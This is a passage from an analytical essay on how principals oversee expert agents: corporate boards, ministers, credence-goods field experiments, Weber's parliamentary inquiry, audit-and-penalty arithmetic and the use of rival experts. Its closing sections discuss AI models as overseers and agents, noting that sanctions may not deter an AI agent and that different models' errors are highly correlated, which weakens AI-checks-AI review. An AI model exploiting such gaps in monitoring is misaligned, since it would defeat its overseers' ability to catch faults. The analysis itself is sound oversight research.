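Dismissal, the boards' strongest sanction, does not appear in the voting record either. At one company the operating figures got so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them. The directors took many months to agree that he was the wrong person for the job. Some of them then told him so, and he found a post elsewhere. The company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive or were doing so during the year. *What Do Boards Really Do?*,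 Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's summary of their findings, reports that at least two of the four departures were forced without leaving any public trace. The threat of dismissal may well have kept some bad proposals off the agenda, but the minutes cannot show how many, and they leave out whatever directors and executives settled in private.

It is hard to know how far these results extend to other companies. Ministers appointed the directors, who received a few hundred dollars per meeting and had no financial stake in their company's success. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue, however, that the boards resembled those of listed companies in size and composition, and that interview studies of large American firms describe much the same behaviour.

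### Conflict and ignorance as things to measure

Boards rejected or changed 4.5% of proposals about personnel and benefits, but only 1% of those about business matters. Directors may be better at judging a pay rise than a joint venture, or executives may have more reason to ask for too much when the subject is pay. The rejection rates don't show how much of the gap comes from directors' knowledge and how much from executives' aims.

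Richard Waterman and Kenneth Meier argued in *Principal-Agent Models: An Expansion?* (1998) that studies of bureaucracy tend to assume that politicians and officials want different things and that officials know more. Both conditions vary from case to case, they argued, so researchers ought to measure them. They proposed treating goal conflict, the principal's information and the agent's information as separate variables. If each can be high or low, there are eight combinations, and the standard model covers only the one with conflicting goals, a poorly informed principal and a knowledgeable agent.

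This criticism of the theory goes a little too far, since the models of advice and delegation in earlier sections include cases where the agent's bias is zero. It is much more damaging to the use of veto counts. A British government normally has a majority in the Commons, so most of the members who could reject a minister's rule belong to the minister's party. For many instruments, both sides may want the same rule, in which case the minister has no veto to anticipate and the members are not abdicating control. A veto count is informative only about decisions on which the two sides would disagree if they had the same knowledge, and none of the three counts separates those decisions from the rest.

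How much more officials know than ministers also varies. An official who has spent twenty years on food labels may know little about how shoppers read them, and a minister who used to run a hospital may know more about hospitals than the civil servants who brief her.

### Experiments with officials and politicians

Experiments avoid part of this problem by changing the information that people receive and keeping everything else the same. Blom-Hansen and colleagues collected data from politicians and officials in five political systems. They reasoned that information can give officials influence only if officials are willing to use it to steer decisions, politicians rely on it, and its presentation affects what politicians want. They tested each condition separately.

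Few officials would admit to a researcher that they manipulate their minister, so Blom-Hansen and colleagues used a *list experiment*. They gave a randomly chosen group of officials a list of harmless statements, and gave the rest the same list plus a controversial one. Officials reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. If, to use invented numbers, the first group agreed with 2.2 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 30% of officials would agree with the controversial statement. This method can estimate how many officials are willing to manipulate their minister, but not how often they do it.

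Politicians have equally good reason to hide how much they depend on officials, since this dependence may make them look incompetent. To measure it, Blom-Hansen and colleagues used a *decision board*, a screen on which politicians chose which information to see from several sources. Their choices showed how much they relied on officials compared with the other sources. Picking items from a screen only roughly imitates political life, as the researchers partly concede.

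To test the effect of presentation, the researchers could give politicians the same facts in different forms. In *Information and trust in political-administrative systems*, Bækgaard, Blom-Hansen and colleagues list several ways an official might vary the presentation. In *equivalence framing* he states one fact favourably or unfavourably, for example by reporting that 90% of patients are satisfied or that 10% are not. In *issue framing* he emphasises some relevant facts and leaves others in the background. He can also exploit politicians' preference for sources that share their ideology.

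The results supported all three conditions. Officials were generally willing to use information to influence decisions, politicians relied on that information, and how it was presented affected politicians' preferences. Random assignment rules out the possibility that officials were merely giving politicians what they already wanted, so these results are better evidence than any count of vetoes that superior knowledge can become influence.

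It does not follow that the influence is large. All three conditions have to be met in the same decision, and moderate effects shrink quickly when multiplied. Suppose that 30% of officials would slant a briefing, that politicians rely on the briefing half of the time, and that slanting it changes one decision in ten. If these are independent, slanted briefings change

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.015,$$

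or 1.5% of decisions. An official who saves his efforts for the decisions he cares about most would do much better than this average suggests.

Politicians' own convictions also limit an expert's influence. In *The role of evidence in politics*, Baekgaard et al. ran survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians and found that they tended to misread evidence that contradicted their existing attitudes. The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this tendency, but attitudes mattered even more when politicians were given more evidence. This resistance makes politicians harder for a biased agent to manipulate, but it also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong.

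### Unnecessary treatments, repairs and detours

Experiments on credence goods come closest to measuring influence directly. Researchers send a trained customer to an expert with a problem whose proper solution the researchers already know. The expert doesn't know he is in an experiment. The researchers can then compare what he recommends or does with what a fully informed customer would have wanted, a comparison nobody can make for the council and its engineer.

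For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. In 28% of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with spare capacity did so more often. Neither the number of dentists nearby nor a practice's general price level made a significant difference.

The patient could refuse, but that would help her little. Suppose that half of all patients with a similar complaint need a filling and that dentists always recommend one to those who do. Of every 100 patients, 50 then receive a correct recommendation and 14 an unnecessary one. When a dentist proposes a filling, a patient who accepts has a 22% chance of getting one she doesn't need, while a patient who refuses has a 78% chance of leaving a bad tooth untreated. Like the principal facing harmful projects earlier, she can only accept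 or refuse every recommendation, and here she should accept.

Gottschalk and colleagues also varied how informed and how well-off the patient seemed. When the patient gave no sign of special knowledge, appearing to have higher social status reduced unnecessary recommendations. Perhaps surprisingly, appearing better informed did not reduce them significantly. This is a reason not to assume that a principal can protect herself simply by looking things up beforehand.

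In taxis, the customer's apparent knowledge did matter. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had passengers ride taxis in Athens while posing as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere or as foreigners. A Greek from another city would not know the best route but would know how fares work. A foreigner would probably know neither. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the city on significantly longer detours. Seeming not to know the fare system raised a passenger's chance of getting a manipulated bill by about 15 percentage points. Drivers thus tended to cheat on whatever they thought the passenger didn't know. They did not treat passengers who seemed rich any differently.

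This is the anticipation reading applied to individual transactions. The driver adjusts to the objections he expects, so a passenger who seems to know the tariff gets a more honest bill without having to complain. A principal's protection therefore depends partly on how much the agent thinks she knows. A foreigner who had studied the fare table but did not look as if she had would presumably not benefit from it until the bill arrived.

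An agent can also expect few objections because the principal has little reason to make them. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) brought computers to repair shops in Austria and reported the results in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*. The average bill was about €70, but it was more than 80% higher when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay, mainly because shops fitted unnecessary parts and charged for more time than they had worked. The customers' knowledge of computers was the same in both conditions. In a survey by Kerschbamer and colleagues, repair shops' main explanation for the difference was that insured customers worry less about the cost.

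Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) found the same thing in Athens, where passengers who mentioned that their employer would reimburse the fare were about 17% more likely to be overcharged. The drivers could not know whether these passengers would check the bill, and apparently guessed that people spending someone else's money would not bother. A town council is in much the same position, because the councillors approve the engineer's plan and the whole town pays for it.

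## What a principal needs in order to use a veto

The taxi drivers and repair shops in these experiments behaved better when they thought someone might object. A principal with a veto gets the same benefit only if the agent believes she can use it. Her *oversight capacity* consists of attention, knowledge from sources other than the agent, the power to make him disclose what he knows, a workable alternative to his proposal, and persistence when the same dispute recurs.

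### Losing one part at a time

The council can lack any one of these while having the other four. For example, it may approve the treatment plan unread because the plan is item 31 on an agenda of 40, even though a chemist on its staff is available to advise it. Overload gave the agent real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model, but a principal who has time to review a proposal may still have no reason to do so. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites Morris Fiorina's argument that oversight takes time and effort but gains members of the US Congress little at elections. A councillor likewise wins few votes by keeping lead out of the water.

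If the council had three free months and every document in the engineer's office, but no chemist, it could check that the sums add up. It could not tell that he had left out a test most engineers would have run, because only he would know the test was missing.

A council may instead have a chemist but no right to the files. The chemist knows that the plan depends on how the new disinfectant affects the oldest pipes, but when she asks for the test results, the engineer tells her they are not ready.

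Even if the council has a chemist and the files, it may have to approve a plant it knows is too large, because nobody has designed a smaller one. In that case, the third premise of the argument for control fails.

A principal needs the staying power to keep refusing, because an agent can often ask again. Suppose the council refuses a bad plan 80% of the time, and the engineer can easily submit it four times. The chance that the council refuses all four times is $0.8^4$, or 41%, so a fairly vigilant council ends up with the bad plan more often than not. Oregon's school officials also succeeded by asking again.

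Because a refusal may need all five parts, strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose that four of them work 90% of the time, that knowledge works only 30% of the time, and that the failures are independent. The council then stops

$$0.9^4 \times 0.3 = 0.20$$

of the bad plans. Raising knowledge from 30% to 40% would add nearly 7 percentage points, while raising attention from 90% to 100% would add about 2. Longer meetings are easier to arrange than a chemist, but here they would do much less good.

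### Weber's right of inquiry

Weber also proposed a remedy for the dilettante's position facing the expert. It appears in his political tract *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland* (1918), or "Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany". The Reichstag, the elected chamber of the German Empire, could refuse laws and budgets but did not choose the government. Weber called this "negative politics".

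Max Weber wanted parliamentary committees to supervise the administration continuously. In *Political Writings*, he argued that they needed the right to obtain technical and official information at short notice through their own inquiries, so that they would no longer depend on what officials chose to tell them. He thought the only real obstacles were the officials' vanity and their wish to remain free of control.

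Weber took one legal objection seriously, which was that the Reichstag set its own procedure, so a majority could refuse to hold an inquiry or design one that would find nothing unwelcome. He therefore wanted a statute to give the right of inquiry to a minority of perhaps a hundred of the 397 members, about a quarter. The minority would have seats on the inquiry, could ask questions and could publish its own report.

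Weber would have kept companies' technical secrets, military technology and ongoing foreign negotiations out of public view, and he wanted a small committee bound to confidentiality to handle the most sensitive matters. He complained that during the war hundreds of people had heard confidential discussions about submarine warfare, and that distorted accounts of some of them had reached the newspapers.

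The right of inquiry lets a parliament obtain information from officials. Weber expected committee work to make politicians more knowledgeable too, though slowly. He pointed out that the important English parliamentary leaders had trained in committees and moved through several government departments. A politician with that training still cannot do the chemist's job, but he has a better idea of what to ask her.

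Weber's account of the crises of 1917 shows that a principal needs an alternative to offer, as well as disclosure and knowledge. The Reichstag could say no, and that July it had, for once, a strong majority that knew what it wanted. When the majority demanded a positive decision from the government, the officials lost control, but the parties could not form a government of their own. After forty years of negative politics, none of them had a politician whom the others would have accepted as a leader. The constitution made this worse, because a member who took government office lost his influence in his party.

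Germany later adopted the minority right. According to the Bundestag's *Committees of inquiry*, the present parliament must set up a committee when a quarter of its members demand one. The committee can summon witnesses and put them under oath. Opposition parties use this right to investigate suspected misgovernment.

Such a right is worth little without enforcement. Taylor's *Ways of Making You Talk* notes that German courts have ruled that the government must answer parliamentary questions properly, whereas the Australian executive often gets away with withholding information it legally owes to parliament. The Austrian Parliament's *A Political Mission* explains that Austrian investigating committees can establish what happened but cannot impose consequences, because only the full National Council can vote a minister out or impeach him. A minority that can force an inquiry therefore still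 needs the majority to act on the findings, or enough publicity to make the majority uncomfortable.

### Inspection and complaints

A principal who cannot look at everything can look at a sample or wait for somebody to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these methods *police patrols* and *fire alarms*. Congress has a hard time seeing what agencies do, but it can set up procedures that let people affected by a decision report problems. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that this takes Congress less effort than patrolling, so a legislature that seems idle has not necessarily given up control.

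An invented example shows why complaints are attractive. Suppose the town's water office makes 500 decisions a year about repairs, connections and charges, and 20 of them harm somebody. Investigating a case costs $400 and always establishes whether the decision harmed somebody. The council can inspect 50 cases at random or investigate only complaints. Of the people who recognise that a decision has harmed them, half complain, and the council also receives 30 unfounded complaints. The table compares inspection with complaints when affected people recognise 60% of the harmful decisions and when they recognise only 10%.

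| | Random inspection | Complaints, 60% recognised | Complaints, 10% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 50 | 36 | 31 |
| Harmful decisions found | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $14,400 | $12,400 |
| Cost per harmful decision found | $10,000 | $2,400 | $12,400 |

Complaints reveal three times as many harmful decisions for less money, as long as people can tell that something has happened to them. When people mostly can't tell, complaints become the more expensive method. If no one can tell, the council pays for 30 unfounded complaints and finds no harmful decisions.

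This is a serious limitation for a principal facing an expert, because the people affected often know as little as she does. A household doesn't complain about a little lead in its water, because lead has no taste. If nobody can recognise the harm, the council can't judge whether the plant is safe from a lack of complaints.

Even among people who recognise a harm, only some complain. The shop owner will hear from a customer who gets somebody else's bill after the merge, but a customer whose invoice has disappeared has no reason to write. US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. The research that Brierley and colleagues review finds that industry groups comment more often than poorer groups, and that agencies tend to favour the changes industry asks for. Gordon and Rashin (2021), who identified everyone with a stake in one Medicare payment rule,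 found that people took part because they expected to lose something, not because they might gain. A council that relies on complaints will therefore hear too little about benefits that its engineer could have provided but did not.

A principal has to use a veto before the decision takes effect, but most complaints come afterwards. Inviting comments on proposals solves this problem only for people who can judge a proposal from its text.

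Where complaints do work, the refusal rate can be far higher than the approval figures in the previous section imply. Brierley and colleagues cite Potter's finding (2019) that US agencies lose about half of the rulemaking cases that courts review. Britain's Parliament rejected perhaps one in 4,000 of the instruments it could have rejected. Courts review only rules that somebody thought worth the cost of a lawsuit, so the difference in rates does not mean that judges are 2,000 times as strict as members of Parliament.

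Political scientists disagree about how much control all this gives Congress. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe two camps. One assumes that experts will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating is the same as abdicating. The other points to the amount of oversight and assumes it is enough. More recent work mostly rejects the idea that Congress is idle. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that congressional committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, often in response to complaints, and Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do even though Congress is poorly designed for it.

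Inspection can find harm that nobody has noticed, provided the inspector knows what to look for. A random sample also helps estimate how many harmful decisions draw no complaint. But finding no harm in a small sample gives limited reassurance. If 30 of the water office's 500 decisions were harmful, 50 random checks would still miss all of them about 4% of the time.

### How large the penalty has to be

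Inspection can also prevent harm, by deterring the agent. Suppose a wrongful decision is worth $G$ to him, the principal checks a share $p$ of his decisions at random, and he pays a penalty $F$ each time she catches him. He expects to pay $pF$, so cheating does not pay if

$$F \ge \frac{G}{p}.$$

An office that checks 50 of 500 proposals has $p = 0.1$ and needs a penalty of ten times the gain. If the engineer gets $6,000 from a supplier for choosing its pumps, he must stand to lose $60,000, including the $6,000 if he has to pay it back. Halving the number of inspectors raises the required penalty to twenty times the gain.

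The formula assumes that a check always reveals a wrongful decision. If a check reveals it only with probability $d$, the penalty must be at least $G/(pd)$. For an inspector who recognises 60% of wrongful decisions, the minimum penalty rises from ten times the gain to nearly seventeen times. If she recognises none, no penalty is large enough, however many files she checks.

False accusations also do harm. Suppose the same inspector condemns 5% of the honest decisions she checks. The penalty then has to be about eighteen times $G$, because honest agents now risk it too. In a year of 500 honest decisions, an agent can expect 2.5 false accusations, with penalties totalling about 45 times $G$, so a good engineer might reasonably choose to work elsewhere.

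The penalty also has to matter to the agent, and principals can usually threaten only so much. If the worst the council can do is dismiss the engineer, and losing his job would cost him $100,000, checking one decision in ten deters him from cheating only for gains of up to $10,000. The council can do better by checking the tempting decisions more often. Suppose 40 of the 500 decisions are contracts on which he could gain $50,000, and he could gain $2,000 on each of the others. Checking 20 of the contracts and 10 of the other decisions deters both kinds of cheating, and takes 30 checks instead of the 50 needed to check one decision in ten.

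Dismissal has a further weakness: the council can use it only once. Suppose the council reviews the whole year in December and the penalty is $10G$ however often the engineer has cheated. Cheating once then gains him nothing on average, but cheating ten times brings him $10G$ against an expected penalty of $6.5G$. Unless the penalty grows with the number of offences, an agent who is willing to cheat therefore gains more by cheating often.

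An AI agent has no salary to lose, so the shop owner cannot assume that the formula applies to it. A later section considers how a refusal or a sanction could affect such a system. She could still learn something about its reliability by checking 50 of its 500 changes, if she could tell a good merge from a bad one.

Even with a human agent, the audit condition does not help much when an engineer, for his own peace of mind, chooses a plant that is larger than needed and costs an extra million dollars, because no file contains proof of his motive.

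### What happens when overseers lack staff or training

Some evidence on capacity comes from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews major regulations for the US president. It can send a draft back to the agency that wrote it. OIRA has no formal veto, but it can in practice delay a rule indefinitely (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007, *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*). Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) found that politics affects these reviews, but that the president has less control over the process when OIRA is short of capacity, even though his formal powers are the same.

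Brierley and colleagues, who report this finding, also review work on American state legislatures, where many members work part-time for low pay. Boushey and McGrath (2017) linked this low capacity to a larger role for officials in the legislative process. Kroeger (2022) found that officials even help write the statutes that define their own authority, which in the earlier model means that the agent helps set his own ceiling.

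These comparisons are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. States that pay legislators poorly may differ in other ways, and an office may run short of staff when agencies send it more difficult rules.

A field experiment in Uganda provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. Raffler (2022) trained local politicians in their mandate and rights and gave them financial information about the officials they oversaw. The trained politicians monitored officials more and made more effort to improve public services, but only in local governments not aligned with the national ruling party. Politicians in aligned governments received the same knowledge and disclosure, but perhaps they had less to gain from challenging officials, or more to lose.

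Adding overseers does not reliably increase the capacity for oversight. Clinton and colleagues (2014) found that Congress has less influence over an agency, relative to the White House, when more committees oversee it. Gulzar and Pasquale (2017) found that officials in India implemented policy better when they answered to one politician instead of several. A single overseer can take the credit for good results, which gives her a reason to pay attention.

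### When review makes the work worse

Oversight capacity is useful, but more review is not always better for the principal. An agent who expects a review changes how he works, sometimes in ways that hurt the principal.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, an agency decides whether to propose a regulation and how much effort to put into it. The overseer can see some of the effort, such as hearings, cost tables and a well-kept record, but not the rest or the quality of the result. She can only approve or refuse the proposal. Both sides prefer better regulation, but they disagree about how good it must be to justify a change.

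The following numbers are invented. If the engineer puts in visible effort $v$ and hidden effort $h$, the quality of his plan is $2\sqrt{v} + 2\sqrt{h}$, and his effort lowers his payoff by $(v+h)^2/4$. Keeping the old plant is worth 4.33 to the council and 2 to him. The council therefore approves a plan only if the visible effort is high enough for it to infer a quality of at least 4.33.

| | No veto | Veto | Same total effort, divided evenly |
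|---|---|---|---|
| Visible effort | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.25 |
| Hidden effort | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| Quality of the plan | 4.00 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Cost of effort | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Engineer's net payoff | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.91 |

The veto improves the plan. It also leads the engineer to spend nearly twice as much effort on what the council can see and about a third less on what it cannot, such as thinking through how forty-year-old pipes will behave. Both sides would prefer the even division in the last column, but he cannot prove that he did the hidden work. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson suggest that this may be why courts get long, lawyerly records from agencies, and that reviewers who study cost-benefit analyses may draw attention away from whatever is hard to count.

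A veto can keep the engineer from preparing a useful plan. If the old plant were worth 2.8 to him instead of 2, he would still prepare a plan if the council had no veto, because he would get 3.00. With the veto, preparing a plan would get him only 2.77, so he would prepare nothing. Yet a plan of quality 4.40 with evenly divided effort would give him 2.94, and both he and the council would prefer it to the old plant.

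Whether the veto benefits the town as a whole depends on what is wrong with the engineer. He may not work hard enough, which Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson call *slack*. In that case, the town loses nothing it cares about when he works harder, and it gains from the better plan. It would even like the council to be more sceptical of new plants than the town itself is, as long as the engineer doesn't give up altogether.

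The other possibility is *drift*, in which the engineer works hard but wants something the town does not. Suppose the town agrees with the council about the old plant, and his time has other good uses. The veto makes him produce a plan just good enough to match the old plant, which leaves the town with 2.77 after subtracting 1.56 for his effort. The town would get 3.00 if he had a free hand and 4.33 if it banned new plants. In the general model, a veto that forces extra effort under drift is always worse than removing either the veto or the agency's right to propose.

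The engineer in the model also wants to disclose his work, because if the council could see all of it, he could satisfy the council with evenly divided effort and get 2.96 instead of 2.77. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that compelling disclosure, which is Weber's remedy, is unlikely to help, and that overseers need more expertise or easier ways for agencies to show what they did. But their overseer can only refuse, and she shares the agency's basic aims. Weber's power to compel is meant for officials who have a reason to keep quiet, either because they expect the principal to replace their plan with her own, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, or because they have something to hide.

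Direct access to evidence can even hurt a principal who understands it perfectly well. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, considers information that comes from an outsider, such as a company that runs trials of its own drug. Suppose the drug has an even chance of being good. Approving a good drug is worth 1 to Congress and refusing a bad one is worth 1.5. Without evidence Congress refuses, which is worth 0.75 on average. It will approve after a favourable trial if such trials give the right answer at least 60% of the time. A company that finds accuracy expensive stops at 60%, and Congress still gets only

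$$0.6 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1.5) = 0.75.$$

If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides instead, and refusing a bad drug is worth 4 to it, it requires 80% accuracy. If the company still thinks the trial is worth running, Congress gets 1.00, more than it could get by reading the results and deciding itself. Tai offers drug approval as a plausible example but does not test the model on it. The model requires an agency that is harder to convince than its principal, but not so hard that the company gives up on research.

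Review can also discourage the agent from learning things. Brierley and colleagues cite a model by Patty and Turner (2021) in which some officials deliberately make uninformed choices because they expect a later review. They also report an experiment in Danish schools by Andersen and Moynihan (2016), in which greater autonomy led to more investment in expertise. Procurement officers in Pakistan also performed better with more autonomy, according to Bandiera and colleagues (2021). These results support the concern about initiative from earlier sections, although giving a school head more freedom over her staff is quite different from no longer requiring an engineer to get approval for a three-million-dollar plant.

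The case against more review is strongest when much of the agent's valuable work is invisible to the overseer and the agent would do a fair amount of it anyway. It hardly applies to bribes or false invoices. It also depends on the kind of review the principal adds. If the council demands another 200 pages from the engineer, it gets more visible effort and possibly a worse plan for the same total amount of work. If it hires a reviewer who can recognise the hidden work, the engineer has less reason to neglect it, but the council has to choose that reviewer without being able to judge her work either.

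## Checking one expert with another

Suppose the council hires a second water engineer to review the plan. The town's engineer says the additive will stop the new disinfectant from drawing lead out of the old pipes, and the reviewer says it won't. The councillors cannot follow the chemistry on either side, so they still have to vote without being able to tell which engineer is right.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether laypeople can have good reasons to believe one expert over another without becoming experts themselves. He thought they could, whereas John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman examined five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts, the experts' interests, and their track records.

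### Judging a dispute without following it

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a layperson cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if she can. The engineer's claim that the additive protects pipes of any age is esoteric for the council. The reviewer's claim that the engineer tested it only on new pipes is exoteric, because any councillor can look up the test report. Most of what experts say in support of their conclusions is esoteric, so the council can rarely assess the argument directly.

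The council can still watch how the argument goes. If the reviewer answers each of the engineer's points and he leaves hers unanswered, Goldman counts that as some evidence that she knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. The exchange would help the council most if it produced a point the council can check, such as the age of the pipes in the test.

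It could also ask more engineers. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the additive works, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two engineers' statements that it does. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, under which the council should multiply its odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not } H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose the council starts at even odds and each engineer gets such questions right 80% of the time. The first fraction is 4, which raises the probability that the additive works to 80%. If the engineers' errors are independent, the second fraction is also 4, and the probability rises to 94%. But if $Y$ is just as likely to agree with $X$ when $X$ is wrong as when he is right, the second fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds no evidence, however many there are.

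The council can get some evidence of whether the engineers reached their conclusions independently without knowing any chemistry. It can ask whether an engineer dug up one of the town's pipes and tested it, or read her colleague's report and found it convincing.

Appraisals by other experts have the same weakness. Goldman treats licences and degrees as a form of agreement, because the people who award them are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. A licence helps rule out a fraud, but it doesn't help choose between the two engineers here, since both have one.

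Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to sponsor the more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. The council should ask who sells the additive and whether its reviewer hopes to design the replacement if the council rejects the plan.

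A bias that everyone in a field shares is much harder for an outsider to notice. If all water engineers learn to fear contamination more than expense, the reviewer will find nothing odd about an oversized filter hall. AI advisers may share a bias because they run on the same model. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) found in scenario experiments that the training a vendor gives a language model changes which interest groups its recommendations favour, and that the organisation using the model can change this only to a limited extent by rewording its instructions. A company that uses two such advisers would presumably get the same priorities from both.

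Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five. A layperson today cannot check a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can. Somebody who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that others don't. The council can compare the engineer's past cost estimates with the final bills, and his past promises about lead with laboratory readings.

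The engineer's track record is least useful for detecting the fault the council suspects, which is overbuilding. An oversized plant produces clean water, so an engineer who always overbuilds has an excellent safety record. The council would need to compare his plants with smaller ones that have worked just as well on similar rivers.

### An adviser who wants the opposite

Goldman treats an expert's interests as a reason to trust the expert less. But a second adviser's bias can also help the principal, because it gives that adviser a motive to object.

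Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) extended the model of unverifiable advice to two experts who speak in turn. Consulting both is always better than consulting one if they are biased in opposite directions, but never better if they are biased in the same direction.

Suppose the river needs $3 million and the engineer, who wants to spend $1 million more than the council does, claims that it needs $4 million. A builder who also likes large plants has no reason to contradict him. The town treasurer does, because he wants to spend $1 million less than the council does, but he would object to an honest figure too. To prevent this, the council could promise to cut $2 million from any figure the treasurer disputes. If the figure is honest, the cut moves spending from $1 million above the treasurer's ideal to $1 million below it, so he gains nothing by objecting. If the engineer has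 inflated the figure, the cut leaves the treasurer better off, so he objects.

A shrewd engineer can get around this rule. When the river needs $3 million, he claims it needs $6 million. The treasurer objects, the council cuts $2 million, and the engineer gets the $4 million he wanted. Krishna and Morgan show that if each expert speaks only once, no equilibrium reveals the whole truth in every case. Letting the experts answer each other's objections can get the whole truth out of them.

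*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about whom to consult. In its model, a second expert can help even if he is at least as biased as the first, and the principal prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. The experts are imperfectly informed and make their proposals simultaneously. The principal can tell only which proposal is higher and must choose one of them.

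Suppose two engineers each want a council to spend $1 million too much, and each is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the need by $1 million. If they propose what they want, each proposal is either exactly right or $2 million too high, so a council relying on one engineer overspends by $1 million on average. If the council takes the lower of two independent proposals, the average falls to $500,000, because it overspends only when both engineers have overestimated. If one of the engineers is replaced by an adviser who wants to spend $1 million too little, the adviser's proposal is always the lower one unless the two coincide, so the council learns nothing useful by comparing them. The two engineers might also raise their proposals once they knew the rule, which would reduce the gain.

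An adviser with an opposing bias is most useful when the experts know the facts and the problem is getting them to share what they know. If the experts are partly guessing, two experts with the same bias can still correct each other's mistakes.

### Paying people to take sides

The experts discussed so far had their information from the start. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider how to pay people to look for information, and explain why two advocates may find more of it than one neutral investigator would.

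Suppose the council can build the new plant, buy water from a neighbouring town, or keep the old plant. There may be evidence for building and evidence for buying. If the council sees evidence for only one change, it makes that change. If it sees both or neither, it keeps the old plant. Looking for either kind of evidence costs an investigator $10,000 worth of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. The council cannot observe the effort, so it bases pay on its final decision.

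A neutral investigator who looks for both kinds leads the council to make a change in

$$2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$$

of cases. If he looks for only one, the figure is 30%. The extra search therefore raises his chance of a reward by only 12 percentage points, because what he finds may cancel what he already has. To make him do it, the council must offer a reward of about $83,000, which costs it $35,000 on average.

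Now the council hires one advocate for building and one for buying, and rewards whichever wins. Each wins 21% of the time if both search, and never wins without searching. A reward of about $48,000 is enough to get both to search, and the two together cost the council $20,000 on average. If a search succeeded at least half the time, no reward of this kind would get a neutral investigator to search twice, because the second search would not increase the chance of a change.

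These figures assume that everyone reports what they find. A neutral investigator with evidence on both sides would be tempted to hide the evidence for one side and collect his reward. Advocates are tempted too, but each has an opponent who gains by finding what he leaves out. *Partisan Advocates* also finds that people who already care about the outcome may cost less to hire. If a decision to build is worth $30,000 to a builder, the council could get the same effort from him for a reward of about $18,000.

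In the model, the council can tell evidence from assertion. If it cannot, the advocates' advantage disappears, because the council may then be paying them for an impressive presentation rather than for evidence.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A principal who cannot judge anyone's arguments might simply use several reviewers and go ahead only if none of them finds a fault. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of faults. If they miss exactly the same ones, 20% go undetected and the council has paid the second reviewer for nothing. In between, with a correlation of $r$ between their misses, the share that goes undetected is

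$$0.04 + 0.16r,$$

so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 12%.

A second AI model is the cheapest reviewer the shop owner can get, but recent measurements suggest that it is often a poor independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three sets of tasks, the largest of which covered 349 models. On one standard set of questions, two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong. They make fewer errors, but a second accurate model is less likely to catch those that remain.

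*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. By comparison, fifteen independent reviewers who were each right 75% of the time would reach a correct majority on about 98% of yes-or-no questions.

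At least one of the fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, and the study concludes that the models collectively "know" the answer. That conclusion is too generous, because if each question had four options, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. Still, all fifteen models were wrong together on only 1.6% of questions, so unanimity would be more reassuring than a majority. But the owner can't count on fifteen models of uneven quality to agree, and when they don't, she couldn't tell from the dissent alone which one to believe.

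Forecasts show a similar pattern, though the evidence is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the models' errors are equally large, averaging $n$ of them multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{n}}.$$

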